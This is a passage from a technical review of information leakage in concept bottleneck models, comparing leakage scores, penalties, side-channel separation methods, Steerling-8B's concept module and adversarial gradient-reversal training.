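Suppose wing colour is the only named concept in the four-species example, and the replacement values come from a second bird that is equally likely to be any of the four species. In a clean model, the side channel carries only the tail pattern. Replacing the concept value changes the prediction whenever the two birds' wings differ, which is half the time. Replacing the side channel also changes the prediction half the time, but the predicted species always has the original bird's wing colour.

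In a model that bypasses its concepts, the side channel carries the full species and the label predictor doesn't use the wing unit, so replacing the concept value doesn't change the prediction. Replacing the side channel changes the prediction 75% of the time, and half of all predictions then have the wrong wing colour. So when concepts are incomplete, the researcher has to check whether the new prediction fits the concept values the model received, as well as count how often the prediction changes.

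Replacement can create combinations that never occur in training, such as red wings with side-channel values found only in black birds. The label predictor may then fail because the combination is unfamiliar, even if nothing has leaked. Drawing the second input from those with similar concepts reduces this problem but makes the test less demanding.

Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of predictions that stay the same when the side channel is replaced with one that doesn't depend on the input. In the simplest version, they average the model's output over the side-channel values of all training examples and compare the prediction with the normal one. A score of 100% means that the side channel never determines the prediction.

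The score is easy to understand, and its sampling error is easy to bound. With n test examples, the chance that the measured score is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For 1,000 examples, the margin at 95% confidence is about 4.3 percentage points. Debot and Marra's worked example gives 2 points, which is too narrow.

When the concepts are incomplete, a model can score low without misusing its side channel. The clean four-species model would score 50%, and the bypassing model, which does misuse its side channel, would score 25%. Debot and Marra do not try to separate the two cases. They regard everything in the side channel as uninterpretable, so they count any reliance on it against the model, whether or not it repeats a named concept. This standard is defensible for someone who wants to read the reasons for a decision. If the aim is only for interventions to work, it penalises a side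 channel for supplying information that the concepts lack.

They also argue that the completeness score of Havasi and colleagues can't replace their own, because a model can predict from the side channel even when its concepts almost determine the label.

### Reading the results of inserting true concepts

Inserting true concepts is the most common of these tests because it is the same as an ordinary intervention. In Park's experiments on CIFAR-100, it raised the hard-concept model's accuracy from 62.0% to 75.1% and sharply lowered the label-free model's. Skirzyński and colleagues found the same contrast in a single run on 25 of the bird species in CUB. Correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a model trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6% and lowered a label-free model's from 84.8% to 44.5%.

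The robot results show that correcting concepts cannot make up for a missing one. After Skirzyński and colleagues corrected every concept, the standard model correctly classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of those with new foot types. When the concept was simply "pointy feet", which covers all ten types, the figures were 93% and 91%, so the gap came from the missing concept.

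A drop in accuracy after intervening with true concept values doesn't prove leakage. CLIP may have learned a different meaning of "hooked beak" from the one human annotators used, in which case the true value gives the label predictor the wrong input. To control for this, Skirzyński and colleagues intervened with the model's *own* answers, rounded to yes or no. If the model gave "antennae" a value of 0.85, they set it to "yes". Rounding keeps the model's answers and removes only the extra detail in their values.

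For the label-free model with concepts labelled by CLIP, accuracy on the robots that received interventions fell by 11.3 points when the exact concept values were replaced with the model's own answers, and by 14.7 points when they were replaced with the true answers. Most of the loss therefore came from discarding the exact values, as expected if those values leak information. For a standard model trained on the concepts in the true rule, accuracy did not fall with the model's own answers and rose by 25.4 points with the true ones.

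Something other than leakage can also cause a small gain from true concepts. The probabilistic model replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent", and trains those vectors to match its concept encoder. Where the encoder couldn't recognise a concept, such as the robots' knees, the two vectors ended up nearly identical, so the correction barely changed the label predictor's input.

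The own-answers control also shows that the energy-based model relies on a direct route from the image. An intervention makes this model switch from the image to its concept values, so even inserting its own answers cuts off that route. Accuracy on the affected robots then fell by 6.0 points with the concepts from the limited sample, for which the model's task leakage was 0.0017, and by 44.5 points with the concepts labelled by CLIP.

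## The case for preventing leakage without an adversary

Many methods reduce leakage without an adversary, either by restricting what the label predictor can receive or by adding a fixed penalty to the training loss. Their main advantage is that people can check them. A designer can confirm from the code that a concept layer passes on only zeros and ones, and anyone can recompute a penalty on new photographs to see whether it is still low. An adversary's failure is harder to interpret. If it can't predict wing colour from the side channel, the channel may contain no information about it, or the adversary may be too small or undertrained. A fixed penalty also leaves a single loss to minimise, while adversarial training trains two networks with opposing objectives.

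This argument's weak point is that a model can satisfy a constraint exactly and still leak in a way the constraint doesn't cover.

### Independent training and hard concepts

In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts, so it never learns that 0.95 and 0.85 stand for different tails. Hard concepts remove the difference between those values.

The hard model of Havasi and colleagues averages over sampled zeros and ones, so its output depends on whether the encoder's probability was 0.95 or 0.85. This dependence does no harm in the four-species example. A label predictor trained on true wing colour gives species 1 and 2 a probability of one half each when the wings are black. If the encoder gives black wings a probability of p, species 1 and 2 each get p/2, and species 3 and 4 each get (1 − p)/2. Species 1 and 2 tie whatever p is, so the model can't use p to tell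 them apart.

Hard concepts alone are not enough to prevent leakage, however. A layer of 112 yes-or-no attributes can carry up to 112 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes only 7.6 bits. If the encoder were also trained on the species loss, it could learn to get a few attributes wrong in a pattern that identified the species. Havasi and colleagues therefore train a hard model's encoder only on the attributes.

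They compared several versions on the bird photographs:

| Model | Species accuracy | Photographs with all 112 attributes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft concepts, independent | 72.8% | 48.1% |
| Soft concepts, joint (λ = 0.1) | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Hard concepts | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Hard concepts, autoregressive | 81.7% | 81.4% |

This comparison favours the hard models because they had a two-layer label predictor instead of a linear one and trained for 150 or 200 epochs instead of 60. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, trained all their basic models for 100 epochs and found a larger drop in accuracy. Joint training with soft concepts reached 70.8% species accuracy, while independent training reached 63.9% with soft concepts and 64.4% with hard ones.

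The cleaned bird attributes are complete, so missing concepts can't explain this loss of accuracy. A label predictor trained only on true attributes doesn't learn which predicted attributes are unreliable. The encoder also predicts each attribute separately, so it can produce impossible combinations.

### Autoregressive concepts and a removable side channel

In 2022, Havasi and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy without allowing leakage. Suppose poor lighting makes black and red wings equally likely in a photograph. An encoder that samples the two attributes separately will report both colours a quarter of the time and neither colour another quarter, so half its samples describe an impossible bird. Their autoregressive encoder predicts the attributes in order and uses each sampled value to predict the next:

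p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(c_K | x, c₁, …, c_{K−1})

After the model samples "black", it can give "red" a probability near zero. This raised species accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7%, within a point of the best joint model. Interventions also spread to other concepts. When a user sets one concept, the model gives more weight to samples in which that value was likely, which changes its predictions for concepts earlier in the order too.

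This approach takes more computation. On a second task, using hospital records to predict a score used to warn of a patient's deterioration, an epoch took 173 seconds instead of 27.

When the concepts were incomplete, they added a side channel of yes-or-no units, 100 of them for the birds. They also trained a small network to predict these units from the concepts alone. A user who needs a full explanation can switch to those predictions, and the output then depends on the photograph only through the named concepts. The side channel closed the accuracy gap with leaking models. Correcting concepts worked about as well as in a model trained on every concept, except when the bird model had only one or two groups of attributes.

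However, nothing in their loss stops the side channel from copying the named concepts, and their evidence that it doesn't copy them comes from inserting true values.

### Penalising extra information in concept values

Later methods keep continuous concept values but penalise the extra information in them. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the usual concept loss requires each unit to contain its concept but doesn't require it to contain nothing else. Their loss adds a third term:

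L_y + β L_c + γ Σⱼ D_KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) )

The encoder adds random noise to each unit, so p(zⱼ | x) is a normal distribution centred on the encoder's output, with a standard deviation of 1. The target distribution q(zⱼ | cⱼ) depends only on the true concept. It is centred on 3 if the concept is present and on −3 if it is absent. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. With these choices, the divergence equals half the squared distance between the encoder's output and the centre of the target distribution.

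Suppose the wing unit's output for black-winged birds is 3.5 if the tail is striped and 2.5 if it is plain. Both values are 0.5 from the target, so the penalty is 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats. Because of the noise, even the best guess of the tail pattern based on the unit's value is right only 69% of the time.

The average penalty is also an upper bound on leakage. It equals I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information about the photograph that the unit adds to its true concept, plus the average divergence between the unit's real distribution for each concept value and the target. A divergence is never negative, so the leaked information can't exceed the penalty. The noise in different units is independent, so the sum of their penalties limits their combined leakage, including information spread across several units. A designer can therefore estimate the bound from new labelled photographs without training a probe.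 This is good support for the claim that built-in constraints are easier to verify, provided the model still adds the noise when people use it.

However, the ceiling may be too high to be useful. At 0.125 nats per unit, 112 units could together leak up to 14 nats, and identifying a bird species takes only 5.3 nats.

Almudévar and colleagues left some properties off the concept list and measured how much the concept units revealed about them. The table gives this as a share of the properties' entropy:

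| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary model | Leakage, strong penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary model | Task accuracy, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (a robot arm holding an object) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (an object in a room) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

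On the two artificial datasets, the strong penalty removed the measured leakage. Accuracy collapsed because the concepts in those datasets contain almost no information about the answer, so the ordinary models must have relied on leakage. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and hardly reduced leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely on varied images and suspect the encoder's capacity is the limit.

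A result with a weaker penalty shows how a leakage score can mislead. On Shapes3D, where the task is to name the object's shape, the penalty cut measured leakage from 18.1% to 2.5%, yet accuracy stayed at 100%. Models that passed on only sampled yes-or-no concepts got 29.7%, so the other 70 points can only have come from leakage. The score did not reflect this leakage because it covers floor and wall colour but not shape.

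Interventions improved where the concepts were informative. Setting a unit to 3 or −3 gives the label predictor a typical value for that concept, a better-founded choice than a percentile of past values. The error of ordinary models sometimes rose after many corrections. Models with a weak or medium penalty generally did best when users corrected only some of the concepts.

Galliamov and colleagues penalise all the information that the predicted concepts contain about the photograph:

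L_y + L_c + β I(X; Ĉ)

They also tried a version that avoids estimating I(X; Ĉ) directly:

L_y + (1 − β) [L_c − H(Ĉ | Z)]

Here Z is the layer before the concepts, and subtracting the entropy H(Ĉ | Z) rewards less confident concept predictions.

Unlike the penalty of Almudévar and colleagues, I(X; Ĉ) includes information that the unit should contain. If the photograph determines the concept, I(X; Ĉ) is the sum of I(C; Ĉ), the legitimate part, and I(X; Ĉ | C), the leak. In the four-species example, a clean wing unit has a penalty of 1 bit, all of it legitimate, but a unit that encodes only the tail has the same penalty, so only the concept loss favours the clean unit.

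The results were still mostly good. On the bird dataset, the penalty raised the accuracy of the jointly trained soft model from 70.8% to about 72.7% and cut its Oracle Impurity Score from 4.69 to about 2.0. This score measures how much individual predicted concepts reveal about other concepts beyond their true relationship. On aPY, a set of photographs of everyday objects and animals, accuracy rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. On the animal dataset, several models lost accuracy, including the hard independent model, which fell from 83.6% to 82.3% with the entropy version.

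It is less clear that compression explains the gains. Galliamov and colleagues tested six values of β, but the results were inconclusive, so they used 0.5 throughout. They also estimated the information in trained models and found that some ordinary models had compressed the photograph more than the penalised ones. They suggest that the ordinary models discarded useful information along with the rest. The penalty may therefore work by changing what the units learn, without reducing the total information in them.

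### Training on the leakage score itself

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned Parisini and colleagues' task-leakage score into a loss. Their model classifies news articles from an image and a short text, using continuous concept values. For each concept, the loss is

{ [I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)] / H(Y) }²

Ordinary mutual-information estimates that sort values into bins give no useful gradient. Moreau and colleagues place a small bell curve on each concept value in a batch and add the curves to get smooth estimates of the distributions. The original score sets negative differences to zero, but they square the difference, which also penalises a unit that contains too little information about the label.

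They also used a Kolmogorov–Arnold layer as the label predictor to reduce the need for leakage. A linear predictor multiplies each concept value by a weight, but this layer passes it through a learned curve, which can level off at high values. The score for a label is still a sum of one contribution per concept, so people can plot and read each curve.

On the news data, the curved layer cut task leakage from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the concept error. The leakage loss reduced task leakage more, from 0.279 to 0.075, and lowered accuracy only from 98.18% to 97.97%. Leakage between concepts also fell, although the loss doesn't target it.

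A low score is weaker evidence when the model has trained on that score. This loss also misses anything the score misses, such as information spread across several units. The "true" concepts here are similarity scores from other neural networks, and may already contain information beyond the concepts they are named for. The intervention results are therefore useful as a separate check. On the news data, this model was the only one of four whose accuracy kept improving as users corrected concepts. The independently trained model improved at first, then levelled off and declined slightly.

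How much independent training hurt performance depended strongly on the task. On 15 bird species, with the smaller of two base networks, the independent model scored 66.2%, Moreau and colleagues' model 79.3% and a network without concepts 91.3%. On a text-only news task, the scores were 86.6%, 90.6% and 90.6%.

### Separating a side channel from the concepts

Penalties on the concept units don't stop a side channel from copying them. Some generative models use an orthogonality loss, which pushes the side channel's vectors to be at right angles to the concept vectors, but vectors at right angles can still carry the same information. For example, if the concept vector is (c, 0) and the side channel's vector is (0, c), they are always at right angles, yet the side channel holds an exact copy of c.

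A covariance penalty would detect that copy because it checks whether the two parts vary together across examples. Zabounidis and colleagues put the concept values of b examples in a matrix C and the side-channel values in a matrix R, then compute

Cov = (1/b) CᵀR

and penalise Σ_{i≠j} (Covᵢⱼ)². As printed, the sum leaves out the entries that pair concept i with side-channel unit i, so a unit could copy the concept with the same number at little cost. If their code did the same, this may partly explain the penalty's weak results.

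They also tested whitening, which transforms the values directly instead of adding a penalty. It takes the combined vector v of concept and side-channel values, subtracts the mean μ, and rescales along the directions in which the values vary:

v′ = D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ (v − μ)

The columns of D are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and Λ holds its eigenvalues. After full whitening, no two units are correlated. Zabounidis and colleagues approximate full whitening in a few steps, because more steps can make training unstable.

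Zero correlation is weaker than independence. Suppose a single side-channel unit r has these values for the four species:

| Species | Black wings (c) | Striped tail | Side channel (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | no | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | no | −1 |

The averages of r and c × r are both 0, so the covariance of c and r is 0. But the wing colour can be read from the size of r and the tail from its sign, so r identifies the species.

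Even a linear label predictor can exploit this by giving each species the score wr − w²/2, where w is that species' value of r. The species whose w is closest to r always gets the highest score. For r = 2, the scores of species 1 to 4 are 2, −6, 1.5 and −2.5. This predictor doesn't use the concept unit, so changing that unit would have no effect.

Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, so a penalty on it would catch this case. The difficulty is estimating it. CLUB, short for contrastive log-ratio upper bound, trains a second network q to predict the side channel from the concepts and then computes

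E[log q(r | c)] for matching pairs − E[log q(r | c)] for shuffled pairs

If r is unrelated to c, shuffling makes no difference and the estimate is zero. Suppose r copies a yes-or-no concept, and q gives the correct value a probability of 0.99. The average log probability is −0.01 for matching pairs and about −2.31 for shuffled ones, so the estimate is 2.3 nats. The true value is 0.69, so this is a valid but loose upper bound. But if q has learned nothing and always assigns each value a probability of 50%, the estimate is zero even though r is a perfect copy. CLUB therefore loses much of the advantage of a fixed penalty, because its estimate depends on how well a second network has learned.

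Zabounidis and colleagues compared the methods by replacing each input's concepts with true values or with those of another input. They trained every label predictor on true concepts to rule out leakage inside the concept values. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Birds, true | Birds, other input's | Knee x-rays, true | Knee x-rays, other input's | CIFAR-100, true | CIFAR-100, other input's |
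|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side channel | 99 | 2 | 96 | 39 | 20 | 1 |
| Side channel, no penalty | 93 | 75 | 78 | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Covariance penalty | 94 | 61 | 82 | 56 | 73 | 59 |
| Whitening | 96 | 60 | 90 | 38 | 68 | 59 |
| CLUB | 96 | 19 | 94 | 40 | 83 | 8 |

On CIFAR-100, where the concepts are the 20 groups, only CLUB made the model depend on the concepts. Another image's group is right one time in twenty, so a model without leakage should score about 5% with another image's concepts. The CLUB model scored 8%. With another image's side channel instead, it scored 11%, the same as the model without a side channel. Models trained with the other methods scored 2% in the side-channel test, which suggests that their side channels carried the whole class.

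CLUB didn't remove all the overlap on the birds. Replacing a bird's attributes with another bird's should have lowered accuracy to about 2%, but it was 19%. Replacing the side channel with another bird's should have left accuracy at 76%, but it fell to 44%. CLUB also lowered accuracy without any replacement, from 79% to 76% on the birds and from 72% to 67% on the x-rays.

The unpenalised bird model weakens Havasi and colleagues' evidence about their side channel. It scored 93% when given true attributes, which looks like a successful intervention, but it still scored 75% when given another bird's attributes. A model can therefore do well with true concepts even when its side channel contains almost everything. Havasi and colleagues' yes-or-no units may be less prone to this, but testing that would require inserting wrong concepts.

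### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs applied a covariance penalty on a much larger scale in Steerling-8B. Its concept module splits the internal state h for each token into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The known part k is a weighted sum of the directions of 33,732 named concepts. The unknown part u is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that have no assigned meaning, and the residual ε is whatever remains. The three parts sum exactly to h, so the split removes no information. It shows how much each part contributes to a token's score, but it doesn't restrict what reaches the output.

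The separation therefore depends on training. The Guide Labs researchers combine four losses with equal weights in pretraining:

L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

L_LM is the loss for predicting missing tokens. L_concept compares the predicted concepts with labels for short passages of text. A label says that a concept appears somewhere in the passage, so the loss uses the probability that it appears at least once, 1 − Π(1 − k_c,t), where k_c,t is the predicted activation of concept c at token t. L_rec trains u to match what is left of h after subtracting the true concepts' directions, which leaves less for the residual. L_indep is the covariance penalty between k and u:

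L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / [d²(B − 1)]

Φ and Ψ hold the values of k and u for a batch of B tokens, with their averages subtracted, and d is the number of dimensions.

Two further measures limit leakage. The first is to drop the residual at random during training, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in mid-training, a shorter second stage. The second is to replace predicted concepts with true ones, as independent training does. The probability of replacement starts at 1, falls to 0.5 during pretraining and reaches 0 by the end of mid-training, because a deployed model has no true concepts to use.

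The Guide Labs researchers argue that a linear penalty is the right one for this design because the output layer is linear, so uncorrelated parts make separable contributions to each token's score. But the four-species example shows that a linear output layer can pick the right answer from a side channel that is uncorrelated with the concept yet fully reveals it. Exact contributions don't rule out leakage inside a concept either. The researchers note that if a "sports" unit also contained information about gender, its reported effect would be correct but its name would be incomplete.

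They tested parts of the design on smaller models of about a billion parameters. They kept the residual because removing it hurt language ability, cutting accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, from about 36% to 31%. Increasing the number of unknown concepts from three times to five times the number of known ones brought no benefit. Storing the unknown concepts' directions in compressed form lowered the share of predictions attributed to concepts from about 90% to 80%. None of the ablations removed the unknown part, so they don't show how much of the model's ability depends on it.

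The share attributed to concepts is also easy to misread. It reached 87.6% in the finished model, but it counts known and unknown concepts together:

(|k·W| + |u·W|) / (|k·W| + |u·W| + |ε·W|)

Here W holds the output weights for the predicted token. A model that made almost all its predictions through unnamed concepts could score just as well.

The separation between k and u improved with scale. L_indep fell as computation increased across the smaller models, and the trend predicted 2.19 for Steerling-8B, which reached 1.55. But L_indep rose sharply during the last third of that model's pretraining, to a peak of about 2.7. The Guide Labs researchers attribute the rise to text with too many hidden tokens and to the model's growing reliance on its own concept predictions. Mid-training then lowered L_indep from 1.91 to 1.55, with an added penalty on the covariance between k and the residual.

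These numbers are hard to translate into amounts of information. Halving every value of u would cut L_indep to a quarter without changing the information in u, although the reconstruction loss discourages such shrinking. In smaller models, L_indep fell by a factor of 3 to 10 during the final stage of training, which switched to predicted concepts and kept only the most active ones. A fall in L_indep is evidence of less linear overlap, but nobody has reported testing whether a nonlinear probe can still recover the named concepts from u.

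Steering tests give a more practical measure. The Guide Labs researchers steered the pretrained model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts, and a language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. They combined the two ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
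| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Adding the concept's direction | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did but produced worse text. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. The researchers concluded that the model hadn't learned to respond to an added direction because its training never included one.

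The researchers therefore added short training phases that insert a concept's direction at tokens where the concept applies. One loss rewards the model for activating that concept, and another rewards it for giving more probability to words associated with the concept. In a controlled comparison during mid-training, these phases raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189 and left benchmark results almost unchanged. Both models had the same separation losses, so the gain came from the steering training. The researchers did not test how well steering would work without the separation losses.

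## The case for an adversary that removes concepts from the side channel

Language models need a wide side channel. Madsen and colleagues gave Steerling-8B three unnamed concepts for every named one. A channel this wide has room for many copies of the named concepts, and a fixed penalty detects only copies in the form it measures. The covariance penalty, for example, misses a side-channel unit whose size reveals the wing colour and whose sign reveals the tail.

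An adversary keeps training alongside the network, so it can learn how the side channel encodes the concepts. If the network starts to encode wing colour differently, the adversary's next updates fit the new encoding. It should therefore find dependencies that nobody thought to penalise.

Some evidence suggests that a learned detector helps most when the channel is wide. Zabounidis and colleagues tested the CLUB penalty, which is not an adversary but also depends on a second network that learns during training. On CIFAR-100, models with no penalty or a covariance penalty responded best to correct interventions when the side channel had about two units, and got worse as it widened, while CLUB models kept improving. With 8 to 32 side-channel units on CIFAR-100, estimated mutual information explained 79% to 88% of the variation in accuracy after correct interventions, and correlation explained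 at most 13%. The bird results were less clear, and with four units correlation explained 70% and mutual information only 8%. Each figure probably comes from about a dozen models, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

### Gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced the best-known way to train against an adversary. They used it for a different problem, in which images from one source were labelled and images from another were not. For example, the labelled images might be plain handwritten digits and the unlabelled ones the same digits over patches of colour photographs. The adversary predicted an image's source from the network's internal features. They trained the network to make this prediction harder, so that a label predictor trained on the first source would be more likely to work on the second. Accuracy on the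 digits over photographs rose from 57.5% to 81.5%, compared with 98.9% when training used labelled examples of those images. The method failed when the labelled images were plain digits and the unlabelled ones were photographs of house numbers.

In a concept bottleneck model, the adversary predicts a concept instead of a source, and it reads the side channel. Let θ_a be the adversary's parameters, θ_z the parameters that produce the side channel, L_a the adversary's loss, L_y the task loss and μ the learning rate. Each training step makes two updates:

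θ_a ← θ_a − μ ∂L_a/∂θ_a

θ_z ← θ_z − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_z − λ ∂L_a/∂θ_z)

The first is ordinary training, which makes the adversary better at predicting the concept. The second lowers the task loss but *raises* the adversary's loss. The weight λ sets how much the second aim counts. (It is separate from the λ that weights the concept loss in joint training.)

Standard training software computes the gradient of a single loss and follows it downhill, which doesn't allow one part of the network to lower L_a while another part raises it. Ganin and Lempitsky got around this with a gradient reversal layer between the features and the adversary. In the forward pass, the layer passes on its input unchanged. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by −λ. It has no parameters to learn. One training step for a model with a side channel then looks like this:

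```
function reverse(z):
    forward pass:   return z
    backward pass:  multiply the gradient by -λ

for a batch of inputs x, true concepts c and labels y:
    c_hat = concept_encoder(x)
    z     = side_channel(x)
    y_hat = label_predictor(c_hat, z)
    c_adv = adversary(reverse(z))

    loss = task_loss(y_hat, y)
         + concept_weight * concept_loss(c_hat, c)
         + adversary_loss(c_adv, c)

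    compute the gradient of loss for every parameter
    move every parameter a small step downhill
```

For example, suppose the side channel has one unit with value 1, the adversary multiplies it by a weight of 2, and the concept is present. The adversary's score is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 that the concept is present. The gradient of its loss with respect to the unit is (0.88 − 1) × 2 = −0.24. Without the reversal layer, training would increase the unit's value and make the concept easier to read. With the layer and λ = 1, the gradient becomes +0.24, so training decreases the value. The adversary's weight is on the other side of the layer, so it receives the ordinary gradient and increases.

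An untrained adversary gives the network a meaningless signal, so Ganin and Lempitsky increased λ gradually:

λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

Here p is the fraction of training completed. λ is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by the halfway point.

The longer paper, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), describes a layer that multiplies the gradient by −1, and it multiplies the adversary's loss by λ instead. The side channel gets the same gradient either way. But weighting the loss also scales the adversary's updates, so an adversary that starts with λ = 0 would learn nothing at first unless the designer gives it a separate weight.

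Gradient reversal is still in use. *LeCellModel* (2026), a model of gene expression, applies it to remove traces of the batch in which a laboratory processed each cell. It also increases λ from zero. Leaving out the adversary lowered the model's overall score for combining data from different batches by 0.09 to 0.20.

### From the adversary's loss to mutual information

The theoretical case for the adversary depends on a link between its loss and the information in the side channel, because raising that loss would be pointless if it only made one classifier fail.

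Let p(c | z) be the true probability of concept value c when the side channel has the value z, and let q(c | z) be the adversary's estimate. The adversary's average cross-entropy splits into two parts:

E[−log q(c | z)] = H(C | Z) + E[D_KL( p(c | z) ‖ q(c | z) )]

The first part is the uncertainty about the concept that remains once the side channel is known, and no adversary can remove it. The second part measures the adversary's mistakes, is never negative, and is zero only if q equals p. The best possible adversary therefore outputs the true probabilities, as *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) proved for its version of the game. This adversary's loss is exactly H(C | Z).

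Since I(C; Z) = H(C) − H(C | Z) and the training data fix H(C), each bit the network adds to the best adversary's loss removes one bit of concept information from the side channel. That loss can't exceed H(C), and when it equals H(C), the side channel contains no information about the concept. For black wings in the four-species example, H(C) is 1 bit.

*FADE* (2025) applies the same reasoning to prompted generative models. At the optimum of its adversarial game, the output contains no information about whether the prompt named an unwanted concept. The paper acknowledges that fully meeting this condition may make the outputs less varied.

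A real adversary is not the best possible one, and the same formula shows what follows. If its loss is L_a, then

I(C; Z) ≥ H(C) − L_a

The designer can observe only the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the leakage. A small or undertrained adversary can have a loss of H(C), which makes the bound zero, even when the side channel holds a perfect copy of the concept. A high bound therefore proves that leakage is present, but a low one doesn't show that leakage is small. The noise-based penalty of Almudévar and colleagues gives an upper bound, so a low value of it guarantees little leakage.

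### Why the output must then use the concept units

Removing the concept from the side channel is useful only if the model then takes it from the concept unit. The chain rule for mutual information says where the label predictor can get concept information:

I(C; Ĉ, Z) = I(C; Z) + I(C; Ĉ | Z)

If I(C; Z) = 0, only the second term is left, which is what the concept unit adds. Suppose the label predictor needs wing colour to tell a black-winged species from a red-winged one. The task loss then trains it to rely on the wing unit, since nothing else provides that information. In the earlier example with nine copies of a concept, the concept unit held a tenth of the total weight W. Once the copies are gone, the unit has to supply all of W, and an intervention has its full effect.

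*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses this arrangement in training, but with an independence penalty instead of an adversary. An encoder e turns a language model's internal representation x into an erased version z = e(x), and a decoder d rebuilds x from z and the concept value c. Since z doesn't contain the concept, the decoder has to use c. To steer, a user keeps z and gives the decoder a different value c′, which produces d(e(x), c′).

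The argument holds only if predicting the label requires the concept. Otherwise, the label predictor can ignore the concept unit even after the adversary removes the concept from the side channel, and interventions on that unit will still have no effect.

The case for an adversary also depends on the concept values being reliable enough to use. Zabounidis and colleagues trained models on the original bird attributes, without the majority vote that cleans them. Models with no penalty made little use of these noisy attributes. Their accuracy was 76%, and it fell only to 74% when they were given another bird's attributes. With the CLUB penalty, accuracy was 73% and fell to 54% after the same swap. The penalty made the label predictor rely on the concepts, as intended, but the concept values were unreliable.

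Correlated properties, such as the colours of a bird's breast and underparts, raise a deeper objection. Suppose only breast colour is a named concept and the two colours agree in 90% of birds. A side channel that encodes underparts colour then carries 0.53 bits about breast colour, and an adversary will remove that information. In principle this loses nothing, because the side channel can instead encode whether the two colours agree. This carries no information about breast colour if agreement is equally common for every breast colour. The label predictor can then work out underparts colour from the agreement signal and the breast unit.

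However, with this code, correcting one mistake can introduce another. Suppose a bird is white all over, but the encoder predicts a yellow breast, so the side channel indicates that the breast and underparts differ in colour. When a birdwatcher corrects the breast to white, the label predictor wrongly infers that the underparts are not white. A side channel that encoded white underparts directly would have been right before and after the correction.

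Marcou and colleagues therefore argue that side-channel units should be neither independent of the concepts nor mere copies of them. Their model treats the scores of concept units and side-channel units as one multivariate normal distribution, with means μ and covariances Σ that depend on the image. When a user sets the concept scores to new values s, the average side-channel scores move to

μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (s − μ_c)

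where r stands for the side channel and c for the concepts. With one unit of each kind, a concept variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, raising the concept score by 2 raises the side-channel score by 1. The correction reaches related properties because the dependence is still there. An adversary that removed it would set the covariance to zero, and the side channel would then never respond.

### An adversary that is wrong or one that is uncertain

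Gradient reversal rewards the network whenever the adversary gives the true concept a low probability. The reward is therefore largest when the adversary is confidently wrong every time, rather than when it performs at chance.

If a concept is present in half of all cases and the adversary is right 90% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions, its answers each carry 0.531 bits of information about the concept, the same as the earlier coin report that is wrong one time in ten. An adversary that is right only 10% of the time also provides 0.531 bits, because reversing its answers makes them right 90% of the time. One that is always wrong provides the full bit, and only one that is right exactly half the time provides no information.

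The derivation from H(C | Z) assumes the best possible adversary, which can't be systematically wrong because it could then improve by reversing its answers. But a real adversary always lags somewhat behind the network. If it assigns a probability of 0.1 to the correct value of a binary concept, its loss is 3.3 bits, although H(C | Z) can't exceed 1 bit. At least 2.3 bits of that loss come from the adversary being out of date, and gradient reversal still rewards the network for this excess.

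Roy and Boddeti proposed training the network to make the adversary *uncertain* instead. The adversary still minimises its ordinary loss. The network minimises the divergence between the adversary's prediction q and the uniform distribution U over m possible values:

D_KL(q ‖ U) = log m − H(q)

This is smallest when the entropy of the prediction is as high as possible. In their example with three classes, if the first class is correct, the predictions (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) have the same cross-entropy, so gradient reversal treats them as equally good. But the first prediction still shows that the second class is unlikely, and its entropy is 1.46 bits, while the second prediction has the maximum of 1.58 bits.

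The two targets also behave differently once the adversary reaches 50/50. On an example where the concept is present, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the adversary's score is −0.5 at that point. Reversing this gradient keeps pushing the score past 50/50 towards the wrong answer. Entropy peaks at 50/50, so its gradient there is zero and the push stops. The uniform target therefore corresponds to erasure, because a wrong adversary would mean that the concept is still encoded, but in reverse.

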